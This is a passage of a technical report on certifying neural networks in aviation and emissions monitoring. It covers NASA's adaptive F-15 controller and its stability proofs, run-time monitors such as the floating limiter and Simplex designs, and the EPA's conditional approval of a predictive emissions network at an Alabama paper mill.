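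Cofer concludes from this that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs might qualify even for functions at DAL A if formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data can rule out unintended behaviour. Networks that process images cannot yet meet that standard. EASA does not yet accept either kind of network at DAL A.

Cofer also observes that the simple applications do not strictly need machine learning, since alternatives already exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. Engineers most need a network when they have no trusted table to compare it with, which is also when they can prove less about it. They can then check it only against a list of dangers that somebody thought to write down. A counterexample still exposes a real fault, but a successful proof is worth less because it covers only the listed dangers.

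## Networks that keep learning in flight

A proven bound on a network's error applies in flight only if the aircraft uses the same weights as the proof, and a network that learns in flight keeps changing its weights. Engineers therefore tried to prove that the aircraft would stay close to the motion the pilot asked for, whatever weights the learning produced. NASA tested controllers of this kind on a modified F-15 fighter, with mixed results.

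### From the X-36 to the F-15

Research on autopilots that adjust themselves began in the early 1950s. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) links its later decline to the crash of the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. In the 1990s, engineers returned to the idea with neural networks.

One of their test aircraft was the X-36, which NASA describes as a remotely piloted, 28% scale model of a tailless fighter. After a 31-flight programme that ended in 1997, the US Air Force Research Laboratory paid Boeing to fly the aircraft with software called RESTORE, whose neural network was meant to compensate for damaged or malfunctioning control surfaces. According to NASA, two flights in December 1998 proved that the approach was viable. Two flights can show that a controller works, but they are far too few to estimate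 how often it would fail.

*Development of a reconfigurable flight control law for tailless aircraft* (Calise et al., 2001) describes a "direct adaptive" version of this method, in which the network corrects the commands without first identifying what has broken.

The first version of NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System was less direct. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes two networks, a fixed one that stored the aerodynamic characteristics of the intact aircraft and a second one that learned in flight. The networks gave the control law estimates of how the aircraft would respond. Tech Briefs reports that an algorithm recalculated the controller's gains (how strongly it reacts to an error) from these estimates in real time. The paper covers verification mainly for the fixed network, because NASA was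 still researching methods for the learning network.

The second version, which flew in 2006, used direct adaptive control. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by the project's pilots and engineers (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues), explains the motive. Crews have landed badly damaged aircraft, but usually through great skill and luck, and an adaptive controller might reduce the need for both.

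A flight controller can also adapt without online learning. In "gain scheduling", an older technique, engineers work out sets of controller settings, called gains, in advance, and the computer selects one according to speed, altitude and so on. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues warn in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification* that people sometimes propose learning systems where gain scheduling would work better. Gain scheduling can also pass the usual software checks, because the computer can only choose among settings that engineers have already examined. The argument for online learning therefore depends on the need to handle damage that nobody foresaw.

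### How the controller works

The F-15 controller has four parts:

1. A reference model turns the pilot's stick movement into the motion that a well-behaved aircraft would make. For roll it is a simple lag, so the roll rate rises smoothly to a value proportional to the stick position.
2. Dynamic inversion calculates which control surface movements should produce that motion. It uses a simplified model of the aircraft, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the aircraft's state (such as its pitch rate), ẋ is how fast the state changes, and u is the position of the control surfaces. Solving for u gives u = B⁻¹(ẋ − Ax).
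3. An error controller compares the actual motion with the reference model and adds a correction. The correction depends on the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
4. The neural network looks for patterns in the remaining error and learns a further correction.

Suppose each degree of surface movement produces a pitch acceleration of 5 degrees per second squared, and the pilot commands an acceleration of 10. Starting from steady flight, dynamic inversion moves the surfaces by 2 degrees. If one of the two stabilators (the movable horizontal tail surfaces that control pitch and much of the roll) then jams, the same 2-degree command produces only half the acceleration. The inversion still uses the old value of B, so it keeps commanding too little surface movement.

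*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes small, separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw, with 7, 6 and 10 weights. Each output is essentially a weighted sum of the inputs. Most weights have a readable meaning, such as an adjustment to a gain or a new link between pitch and roll. Engineers on the ground could watch the weights during a flight but could not know in advance what values the weights would take, which was a greater difficulty than opacity.

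### The learning law

Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the rule that changes the weights. For a single weight W with input φ, it is

dW/dt = −G · (Z·φ + L·|Z|·W)

and the network's output is W·φ. Z is the learning signal, a weighted mix of the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The product Z·φ assigns blame, because a weight changes quickly only if its input is large while the error is large. G, the adaptation gain, sets the speed of learning. The last term pulls the weight back towards zero, more strongly for a larger weight or a larger error, and L sets the strength of that pull.

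In the example, let φ be the commanded acceleration of 10, let Z be the shortfall of 5, and let the controller subtract the network's output from the command. Assume also that the aircraft responds instantly and that the error controller is switched off. The F-15's computer updated the weights every 0.0125 seconds. With W starting at zero and G = 0.04, the first update is

−0.04 × 5 × 10 × 0.0125 = −0.025

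The network's output becomes −0.25, the command rises to 10.25 and the aircraft delivers an acceleration of 5.125. Without the L term, the shortfall halves in about a third of a second and W approaches −1, which doubles the command and cancels the effect of the jam. With G a hundred times larger, the first update overshoots to an acceleration of 17.5, and every later correction increases the error.

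A strong pull from the L term keeps the weights small but also leaves some of the error uncorrected. If L is 20, for example, the weight settles at −0.5, where the two terms in the bracket cancel, and the aircraft delivers only 7.5 of the 10 the pilot wanted.

As further restraints, NASA capped the size of the network's weights and added a "dead zone", a range of trivial errors to which the network would not adapt. Engineers set the limit of this zone at 120% of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

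### What the stability proof guarantees

Larson and colleagues state that a Lyapunov proof guarantees limits on the tracking error and the network's weights. Such a proof uses a quantity that behaves like energy and shows that it cannot keep growing.

A simplified case with one axis and one weight shows the reasoning. Let e be the tracking error, which here also serves as the learning signal, and k the strength of the error controller. Let W* be the ideal weight and d the largest disturbance that would remain even with that weight. The energy-like quantity is

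V = ½e² + (W − W*)² ÷ 2G

which is zero only when the aircraft follows the reference model exactly and the weight is ideal. A wrong weight pushes the tracking error up, but the learning law contains a matching term that cancels this push in the calculation. What remains is

dV/dt ≤ −|e| · (k|e| − d − L·W*² ÷ 4)

V therefore falls whenever the error is larger than (d + L·W*²/4) ÷ k. A similar calculation shows that V also cannot grow when the weight is far from its ideal value, so both the error and the weight stay bounded. This holds for every learning history that meets the assumptions.

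But the limit depends on d and W*, and both depend on the damage. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning*, makes the same point about real controllers. Lyapunov theory can show that learning errors have a limit, but engineers cannot calculate that limit without the detailed dynamics of the system. They do not have those dynamics for damage that nobody foresaw, so they cannot rule out a bounded error that is still large enough to break the aircraft.

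The proof also doesn't limit how long learning can take. Jacklin and colleagues think a learning system in a damaged aircraft may have only a few seconds to be useful, but they know of no general method that guarantees learning within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft. Faster learning requires a higher G, which can cause instability. Learning can also go wrong when the aircraft is well controlled, because the remaining errors are then mostly sensor noise, which the network may start to fit.

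The equations also omit the pilot. A pilot who feels the aircraft respond oddly changes how they fly, so the pilot and the network are adapting to each other. If their corrections are out of sync, they can cause a pilot-induced oscillation, in which each attempt to steady the aircraft makes it swing further.

Jacklin and colleagues argue that learning software is predictable in principle, despite a common objection, because it does the same thing every time given the same starting state and inputs. The practical problem is that pilots or computers may switch the learning on or restart it in mid-flight, from a state nobody tested.

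The proof contributed little to the F-15's clearance. Burken and Larson report that the project's attempt to use Lyapunov methods for verification "was not conclusive". This is compatible with the guarantee that Larson and colleagues cite, if that guarantee covers an idealised controller. The real controller had dead zones and capped weights, ran on a digital computer, and moved control surfaces that could reach their stops. The project instead limited what the network could command, using a run-time monitor that could disengage it.

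### Testing before flight

Much of the verification was ordinary software work. The team designed the controller as block diagrams and translated them automatically into code. They ran the same check cases on the diagrams, on the code in a desktop computer and on the flight computer connected to a simulated aircraft. For each written requirement, a test conductor and a witness recorded a pass or a fail. The team fixed some failures by changing settings. They worked around others that they considered minor, leaving the software unchanged.

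Bomben and colleagues count about 450 possible test configurations, so many that they used only a small subset. They dropped supersonic flight because of design difficulties and limited resources. The remaining operating envelope ran from 15,000 to 35,000 feet and up to Mach 0.95. In the 2006 flights, the network adapted at only one test condition, Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet. The team flew only manoeuvres for which a structural model predicted loads within 70% of the design limit.

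Simulation also showed that, with one stabilator jammed, the original controller let a command in one axis produce strong unwanted motion in another, and switching on the network did not help. The cause was the way dynamic inversion combined yaw with roll. The engineers replaced the yaw part with a conventional controller, and the network could then handle the rest.

Larson and colleagues describe a later test of an improved version, Gen 2a, in which an engineering pilot flew the simulator with no simulated failures. The aircraft handled well, but four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout each test, at both high and low air pressure on the airframe. They remained far below 1, and disengaging the network disturbed the yaw rate by at most 0.7 degrees per second. This growth is consistent with a proof that the weights are bounded, because a weight can grow for a whole flight and still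 be below its limit. But the weights had not settled, and a longer test might have ended with different values.

### Flying with a jammed stabilator

In early 2006 two test pilots flew the F-15 in formation with another aircraft, a task that demands precise control. They flew it with no failure, with a simulated jam of the left stabilator, and with the jam while the learning network was on. To simulate the jam, the flight computer froze the stabilator at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it.

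With the jam, pulling the stick back produced about half the usual pitching force, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the aircraft then rolled more than it pitched. In measurements by Bomben and colleagues, keeping the wings level with the 4-degree offset required a change of more than 5 degrees in each aileron.

The project's goal was to improve handling by one level on the scale pilots use to rate it. Pilots score an aircraft from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control), and engineers group the scores into levels such as "satisfactory" and "acceptable". With the network on, pitch response was generally better, but the aircraft tended to go into pilot-induced oscillations in roll. The network had removed some of the error but introduced a handling problem, and a limit on tracking error does not rule out such problems.

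To analyse these flights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes held the weights at their end-of-task values. This let them use standard methods for fixed controllers, but the results do not describe how the aircraft behaves while the weights are changing.

Results were better when the team instead simulated a loss of stability by altering how the canards, small wings near the nose, responded to the angle of the oncoming air. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that adaptation improved the stability margins, which measure how far an aircraft is from losing stability. In an earlier simulation by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, the network clearly reduced the initial jolt from a canard fault in one direction but made no difference for a fault in the other, which suggests that the benefits depend on the particular failure.

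Gen 2a later flew with a jammed stabilator too. Larson and colleagues fed the pilot's recorded inputs into the simulator and found that the simulated aircraft matched the real one very well, apart from the network's small yaw signal. The match supports using simulation for failures that engineers have modelled, but it cannot show that the simulator is accurate for damage they have not modelled.

### What NASA cleared

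Larson and colleagues write that the aircraft was "certified for flight test", which this report calls clearance for research flight. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center, which ran the tests, let one heavily modified aircraft carry the network within a restricted flight envelope, with test pilots on board and engineers watching from a control room. Engaging the network with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room approved each selection. No civil authority found that the controller met the rules for passenger aircraft.

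The failure was also simulated, which made the clearance easier to justify. Both stabilators still worked, so the conventional controller was a sound fallback if the network performed badly. In an aircraft with real damage, the conventional controller may no longer work.

### The 2016 study for the FAA

In research for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues, from Honeywell and NASA, recognised that when a network directly rewrites a flight controller, designers may be unable to set safe limits for the learned values or provide a backup. Safety may then depend entirely on the analysis done before the aircraft enters service.

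The controller checked against DO-178C was hypothetical, and would apply what it had learned only when triggered by an event such as a failure. The table summarises the main results.

| Task under DO-178C | Difficulty with online learning | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking requirements into smaller ones | Stability must survive every step, and behaviour depends on past learning | Use the mathematical model of the system as the software requirement |
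| Tracing code to requirements | Reviewers cannot easily show that all behaviour is intended | Prove the safety properties of the code |
| Checking time and memory use | The worst case depends on the learned values | Monitor computing resources in flight |
| Testing against requirements | Tests cannot cover all learned values, and the right output is hard to predict | Generate tests and expected results by formal methods, and add random simulations |
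| Measuring test coverage | Running all the code does not show how many learned states the tests covered | None yet |
| Following coding standards, separating programs | Probably no harder than usual | – |

Wilkinson and colleagues also set out the requirements designers should meet first for the whole system. The controller should be provably stable and learn fast enough, and monitors should check in flight that the proof's assumptions still hold. The controller should take over only when needed, switch on and off smoothly, and stop learning when the data contains nothing useful. The F-15's dead zones and weight caps are early examples of such measures.

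Wilkinson and colleagues thought all this could fit within the existing regulations, but two necessary techniques did not exist. One would divide the possible learned states into a manageable number of groups, so that testing one state could stand for testing many. The other would measure what share of those states the verification had covered. They also left their analysis of the objectives unfinished for lack of resources, and recommended trying the whole approach on a real adaptive system.

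The study is research and does not set FAA policy. It had no civil aircraft to cite as an example of adaptive control, so it cited a guided bomb that Boeing was already producing with the technology. Such a weapon does not need civil certification.

It is hard to establish whether any authority has approved online learning in a civil aircraft since then, because agreements between applicants and authorities are often not public. The FAA's plan to begin with "learned" AI makes such an approval unlikely, and EASA's draft guidance does not cover online learning, only models that developers freeze before approval.

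## Monitors that disengage the network

NASA had no conclusive proof that the F-15's learning controller was safe, so it argued that a network does not need to be trusted if simpler logic, called a run-time monitor, disengages it before it does harm. Engineers can verify the monitor in the ordinary way. The argument applies to both fixed and learning networks, because the monitor checks only what the network does. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the fallback work.

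### A fixed limit that tripped too late

The F-15's flight control system had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a separate processor with no backup. Larson and colleagues write that this kept the hardware and software simpler but added risk. The worst failure they expected was a "hardover", a faulty command that moves a control surface rapidly and holds it there. The pilot also required that disengaging the network not change the aircraft's acceleration from steady flight by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

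The first monitor checked more than a dozen measurements, including roll rate, acceleration and altitude, against fixed limits. If any went out of range, the flight computers dropped the network and returned to the conventional control laws. In a simulated nose-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. Larson and colleagues considered both responses unacceptable.

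A lower limit would have tripped earlier, but it would also have tripped during the test programme's 4 g turns. A hardover changes the network's command immediately but affects acceleration only later. NASA therefore added a second monitor, the "floating limiter", that checks the command.

### How the floating limiter works

The network commands an angular acceleration in each axis, in degrees per second squared. The limiter places a window around this command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. The window follows the command at a slow, fixed rate, so a command that keeps going in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then restricts the command to the window's rate, signals the network to stop learning, and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge when the time runs out, the flight computers disengage the network. They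 also disengage it if the command leaves a wider, fixed range.

For pitch, the window extended 52 units either side of its centre, the timer ran for 0.1 seconds, and the drift rate before any failure was 1 unit per second. Suppose the command is zero and a fault makes it jump to 250. The limiter passes on only 52, about a fifth of the faulty command. This rises to 52.1 over the next 0.1 seconds, and then the network is disengaged.

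Such a tight window would also disengage a healthy network that was responding to a jammed stabilator. The engineers therefore used one drift rate before the failure, another for the three seconds after it began and a third after that. With the stabilator jammed at its normal position, the pitch window drifted at 50 units per second during those three seconds and at 90 afterwards. A network that built up its correction at 40 units per second could reach 120 in three seconds without touching the edge of the window, but a sudden jump to 120 would disengage it.

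The limiter reduced the peak in the pitch test from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g. Level flight is 1 g, so the change was about 1.3 g, within the pilot's limit. With the limiter, the pilot had to avoid pulling the stick back faster than the window could drift. Larson and colleagues thought this was a reasonable compromise because normal manoeuvres, such as steadily tightening turns, were still possible.

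### A fault every half second

The effect of a hardover depends on what the aircraft is doing, so the engineers simulated full rolls, 4 g turns and rapid roll reversals at 3 g. They repeated each manoeuvre with the hardover starting half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They calculated the loads with a model of the airframe and did not fly any condition in which a load exceeded 80% of the design limit. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller.

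Two of the simulated cases, both starting from level flight, show how much difference the limiter made:

| Simulated failure before the hardover | Peak vertical acceleration, without → with limiter | Peak sideways acceleration, without → with limiter | Highest fuselage load without limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canard fault | 11 g → 2.5 g | 2.5 g → under 0.25 g | Over 200% of design limit |
| Left stabilator jammed | 8.5 g → 2.5 g | 1.75 g → under 0.25 g | Over 150% of design limit |

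With the limiter, the fuselage loads in both cases stayed well below 80%.

With this kind of test, the engineers did not need to consider the endless values the weights could take or know why the network might fail, because they tested the worst sudden command it could send. But a wrong command that built up more slowly than the window drifted would stay inside the window, and the fixed limits, the pilot and the control room would have to catch it.

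In some simulations the limiter also disengaged the network when it should not have, either almost as soon as the network came on or in the middle of a manoeuvre. This happened mostly with the largest stabilator and canard failures, when the network's help would have been most useful. The simulations used pre-programmed stick movements, and the problem went away when the team replaced these with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. If a condition exceeded the 80% limit partly because of the pre-programmed movements, the team could also rerun it with recordings and fly it if the loads were then acceptable. The clearance therefore depended partly on the pilot flying as the recorded pilots had.

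### The Simplex architecture

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of this design, which engineers in many fields have invented independently. In one version, the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the system, and decision logic switches from an unverified primary controller to a backup when danger is near. The safety proof covers the backup and the switching, so engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating the proof.

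Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that break no rule now and states from which the backup can still prevent a violation. Only the second group is safe. For a vehicle heading towards a wall at distance d, with maximum braking a, the highest safe speed is

v = √(2ad)

A vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 50 metres if it is travelling at 20 m/s or less. At 25 m/s it needs 78 metres, so with 50 metres to go it can no longer stop in time, even though it has not hit anything yet. The F-15's first monitor made the mistake of checking only whether the aircraft had already crossed a limit. If the monitor takes half a second to react, a vehicle at 20 m/s covers another 10 metres, so the monitor has to act with 60 metres to go.

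Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, but this becomes intractable for complex vehicles. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre on board and switch to it while it would still work. These simulations become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the second method and has been in service since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is good evidence for the architecture, although the primary controller was a human pilot rather than a neural network.

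Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers counted an activation as a nuisance if 1.5 seconds or more remained.

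Another kind of monitor adjusts the primary controller's command just enough to keep it safe instead of switching to a backup. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applies assurance arguments to a neural controller with such a monitor, using US military airworthiness criteria. It is a research proposal, and the military has not used it to approve a controller.

### ASTM F3269 and the taxiing tests

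In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard for safely limiting the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) treats a neural network as one such function. The hope was that the FAA would accept monitors built to the standard as sufficient, so that a developer could keep changing the network without recertifying the aircraft. This would save a lot of work, since a retrained network otherwise needs new evidence. But FAA acceptance was still a goal in 2020, and the standard itself is guidance.

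F3269 also allows for several backup manoeuvres, for instance to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These dangers can arise together, and Hobbs and colleagues describe choosing between manoeuvres as an open research problem.

Collins Aerospace and Boeing tried the architecture on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images. Three monitors estimate the same distance using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and a selector picks the one with the highest confidence. If the aircraft is straying too far, the system orders it to slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the logic for these orders from formal specifications, with proofs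 that they were correct.

To provoke failures, the team trained one version of the network only on morning images and had it taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon. They trained another version only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases.

The work was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a live exercise with a small aircraft. The safety software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it, and stopped the aircraft when noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera image. DARPA does not report the number of runs or the rate of missed dangers, so the exercise shows that the design can work but not how reliably. The programme manager said important work remained before anyone could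 deploy the technology.

### A collision avoidance network with a 2% failure rate

The next test took place in the air. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a Boeing network that plans a route around another aircraft and back to the original course. It was trained on about a million simulated encounters. The network produces a plan of 20 waypoints for the next 400 seconds in under 60 milliseconds, and a monitor can check the plan before the aircraft follows it.

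The network succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that it cannot work without a safety layer. The simulated task was also easier than a real one, because there was only one intruder aircraft, it never reacted, and the network had perfect knowledge of both aircraft.

Boeing demonstrated the system in 2021 on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, near Moses Lake in Washington State. In the design that Cofer presented in 2023, the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The monitor predicts where both routes and the intruder's path will lead, and a selector chooses between the plans. Collins tested this design with various encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. As with taxiing, the published results are demonstrations and don't include a measured failure rate for the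 whole system.

Other groups have since flown similar designs on drones. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests in which a monitor runs independently of an unassured autopilot, assesses risk in real time and can start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to test neural controllers intended for spacecraft.

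No public record shows a civil authority approving a neural network because a run-time monitor would catch its errors. The Boeing tests and the F-15 flights were research. Auto GCAS is in routine military service, but it does not monitor a network.

### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs a danger signal it can measure. The F-15 limiter used the network's command, and Auto GCAS uses a terrain map and the aircraft's position. Such a signal is much harder to find when the network handles perception, because the network itself is supposed to recognise the danger. If it misses an obstacle in a camera image, its output looks the same as when the runway is clear.

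The taxiing system avoided this problem because GPS can also measure the distance to the centreline. But the network is less necessary where conventional methods can make the measurement. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a monitor if a simple controller would meet the requirements.

A monitor can instead check whether an image resembles the training data, as one part of the taxiing system did, but the network can still misread a familiar image. Dangerous changes are also not always obvious to a person. Agogino and colleagues analysed a taxiing network trained only on images from 9 a.m. and found that its performance dropped dramatically after about 2 p.m. because the light and shadows were different. A dark spot on the image, like dirt on the lens, could send the aircraft off the runway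 if it covered the area near the horizon or, more surprisingly, a patch close to the front wheel.

A monitor also needs enough time to act. In most of the Boeing network's failed simulations, the intruder started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable, with or without a monitor. Disengaging the network earlier leaves more time but causes more false alarms, and each false alarm takes away whatever benefit the network provides.

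The fallback has to be safe from whatever state the network leaves the aircraft in. A taxiing aircraft can stop, although stopping on an active runway is a hazard. For an aeroplane in flight, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle as one safe state, provided the aircraft can reach it. On the F-15, the conventional controller was a good fallback because the damage was simulated.

The monitor should not fail for the same reason as the network. NASA put the F-15's monitors in the flight control computers, separate from the network's processor. The taxiing monitors were less independent. The conventional image processing relied on camera images, as the network did, so dirt on a shared lens could mislead both. The image-based position estimate could also reset the GPS estimate, and either could supply the starting point for the inertial estimate, so one bad image could affect all three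 estimates.

Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one such command in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours, which is the FAA's guideline for a hazardous failure. But if 1% of the dangerous commands come from a fault that also keeps the monitor from detecting them, one gets through about every 100,000 hours. Improving the monitor's logic would barely change that figure, because the monitor would still miss the commands caused by the shared fault.

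## Matching a trusted instrument: neural networks for emissions monitoring

Neural networks are easier to check in emissions monitoring than in aircraft, where run-time monitors often lack an independent measurement to compare the network against. A network's estimate of the pollution leaving a chimney can be compared with readings from a gas analyser in the chimney. The EPA formally approved a neural network on this basis, with conditions, at a paper mill in Alabama.

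### Estimating pollution from process sensors

Burning fuel produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to ground-level ozone. To limit NOx, US regulators capped the total emissions of groups of plants and made each owner hold allowances for what its plant emits. The owner therefore has to measure NOx continuously, usually with two analysers that sample the exhaust for NOx and oxygen.

A predictive emission monitoring system replaces the analysers with software that estimates NOx from sensor readings on the turbine or boiler, such as fuel flow, load and temperature. To train it, engineers record those readings while an analyser measures the actual emissions, normally for a week or longer and over a wide range of conditions. The main attraction is lower cost. EPA's *Final Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems* (2006), the decision on the Alabama mill, estimates that two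 such systems at one site would cost about $51,700 a year to run and check, compared with $125,400 for two sets of analysers.

### The legal test

An owner who wants to use an alternative to the analysers must satisfy Subpart E of 40 CFR Part 75, a federal rule from 1993 that does not mention neural networks. The current text, *Alternative Monitoring Systems* in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), requires the alternative to be at least as good as the analysers in four respects. For reliability, it must be able to give valid hourly averages for at least 95% of a year's operating hours. For accessibility, the owner must keep and report the data in the required form. For timeliness, the system must be able to issue each day's record within 24 hours.

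The fourth, precision, takes the most work. The owner runs both systems side by side for at least 720 operating hours, collects paired hourly readings for at least 90% of those hours, and applies three statistical tests.

1. The correlation coefficient, r, is 1 when the two sets of readings rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated. A system with r below 0.8 is unacceptable.
2. The F-test compares how widely the readings spread around their averages. F is the variance of the network's readings divided by the variance of the analyser's, and the system fails if F exceeds a critical value, which is about 1.1 for a test of this length.
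3. The bias test takes the average difference d between the analyser and the network and compares it with an allowance for chance, 1.96 × s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of the hourly differences and n is the number of hours. If d is larger than the allowance, the network reads too low, and the owner must multiply its later readings by a correction factor.

Each test detects a different fault. A network that always gave the analyser's average would show no bias or excess spread, so only the correlation test would catch it. A network that read exactly 15% low would correlate perfectly with the analyser but fail the bias test. A network that doubled every rise and fall around the average would fail only the F-test, with F = 4.

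A network that halved every rise and fall in emissions around their average would pass all three tests, with F = 0.25. It would under-report the dirtiest hours and over-report the cleanest. Its total, which is what the trading programme charges for, would still be correct.

### The Mahrt paper mill

In 1998 MeadWestvaco, the mill's owner, installed a neural network from Pavilion Technologies on a 25-megawatt gas turbine to comply with a different rule. In June 2002 it petitioned to use the network under the trading programme as well. EPA gave conditional approval in January 2003, reserving the right to add tests after two field studies. The agency invited public comments in 2005 and received none. Its final approval, in April 2006, also covered a second network, on a boiler.

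The turbine's network has six inputs: fuel valve position, gas flow, load, inlet air temperature, exhaust temperature and burner mode. The table shows the results for both networks. A positive difference means the network read too low.

| Output | Average difference | Allowance for chance | r | F | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, NOx (parts per million) | −1.175 | 0.069 | 0.82 | 0.472 | Passed |
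| Turbine, NOx (pounds per million Btu of fuel) | −0.005 | 0.000 | 0.78 | 0.565 | Recorded as passed |
| Turbine, oxygen (%) | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.431 | Failed on correlation, accepted |
| Boiler, NOx (pounds per million Btu of fuel) | 0.0325 | 0.0017 | 0.951 | 1.042 | Failed on bias, accepted with a correction |

The turbine results come from 889 paired hours. The comparison lasted almost 1,500 hours, but for about 600 of them the mill was also running duct burners, which add heat to the exhaust to make more steam. The approval does not cover operation with duct burners, so only about 60% of the operating hours were usable. EPA acknowledged that this did not technically meet the 90% rule but considered the rule's intent met, because 889 hours is more than 90% of 720.

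The network overestimated NOx by an average of 1.175 parts per million. The bias test penalises only underestimates, and an underestimate of that size would have been 17 times the allowance. The F value shows that the network's readings varied less than the analyser's, with a standard deviation about 69% as large, so the network probably smoothed out some of the peaks.

The r of 0.78 is harder to explain. EPA calculated this row itself, because the mill uses pounds per million Btu to work out its total emissions. EPA printed "Since r > 0.8, the model passed" beside the figure. Rounding cannot explain the discrepancy. Either 0.78 is a misprint or EPA approved an output that had failed the agency's own test, and EPA gave no explanation. The shortfall is small, but this output determines how many allowances the mill needs.

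EPA openly set aside the correlation test for oxygen. In every hour but one, the network's estimate was within 0.5 percentage points of the reference, the error that the rules allow an oxygen analyser in its calibration checks. In the remaining hour the difference was 0.8 points, but EPA considered that reading suspect because it was the second one collected and was more than 11 standard deviations below the network's average.

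This decision was reasonable because the oxygen level hardly changed during the test. Its standard deviation was about 0.1 points, and with so little variation, a correlation mostly reflects noise. But the steady oxygen level also makes the result less impressive, since a program that always printed the average would have been within 0.5 points in at least about 96% of the hours. The test did not show that the network could follow a real change in oxygen, so the approval relies on keeping the turbine in conditions where oxygen stays steady.

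The boiler's network, by contrast, followed the rises and falls in emissions closely but read about 14% too low, so EPA required the mill to multiply the network's output by 1.161.

### The price of leaving the envelope

The approval for the turbine applies only when it burns natural gas, without duct burners, in the burner mode used at 70% to 100% load. EPA also set an operating envelope for the inputs. For example, load must be between 16.9 and 27.1 megawatts, and the inlet air between 40 and 123 °F.

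If an input goes 5% or more beyond its range, the mill must report the "maximum potential" emission rate until the input returns. This rate is deliberately high, at 0.700 pounds per million Btu when the turbine burns only gas and 1.200 when it burns any oil. The mill must also report it during start-up and shutdown. When the duct burners run on gas, the mill reports a lower but still conservative 0.116.

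Suppose a turbine burns 300 million Btu an hour and actually emits 0.1 pounds of NOx per million Btu. The owner reports 30 pounds in a normal hour but 210 pounds in an hour outside the envelope, and needs allowances for all of it. The turbine keeps running as before. The fallback is only a number, unlike the F-15's backup controller, so it is always available.

EPA let the boiler's envelope extend beyond the test data for one variable, humidity. The highest humidity during the test was 120.7 grains of water per pound of dry air, but EPA allowed readings up to 140 because the mill had submitted data showing a linear relationship between humidity and the network's output. This relationship describes the network's behavior and is weaker evidence of how the boiler behaves.

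### Failed sensors, retraining and monthly audits

A broken sensor can give a false reading that still lies within the envelope. The software therefore has to compare each sensor with several others every minute, and calculate a substitute value if one seems to have failed. To decide when an alarm should sound, EPA required the mill to simulate failures on the turbine's network under at least four operating conditions:

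1. Fail each sensor in turn and see how far the estimate moves when the network uses the substitute value. If the worst error exceeds 10%, the alarm must sound whenever any one sensor fails.
2. Otherwise, fail the worst sensor together with each of the others. If the worst error now exceeds 10%, the alarm must sound when any two sensors fail.
3. If even these pairs stay within 10%, the alarm can wait for a third failure.

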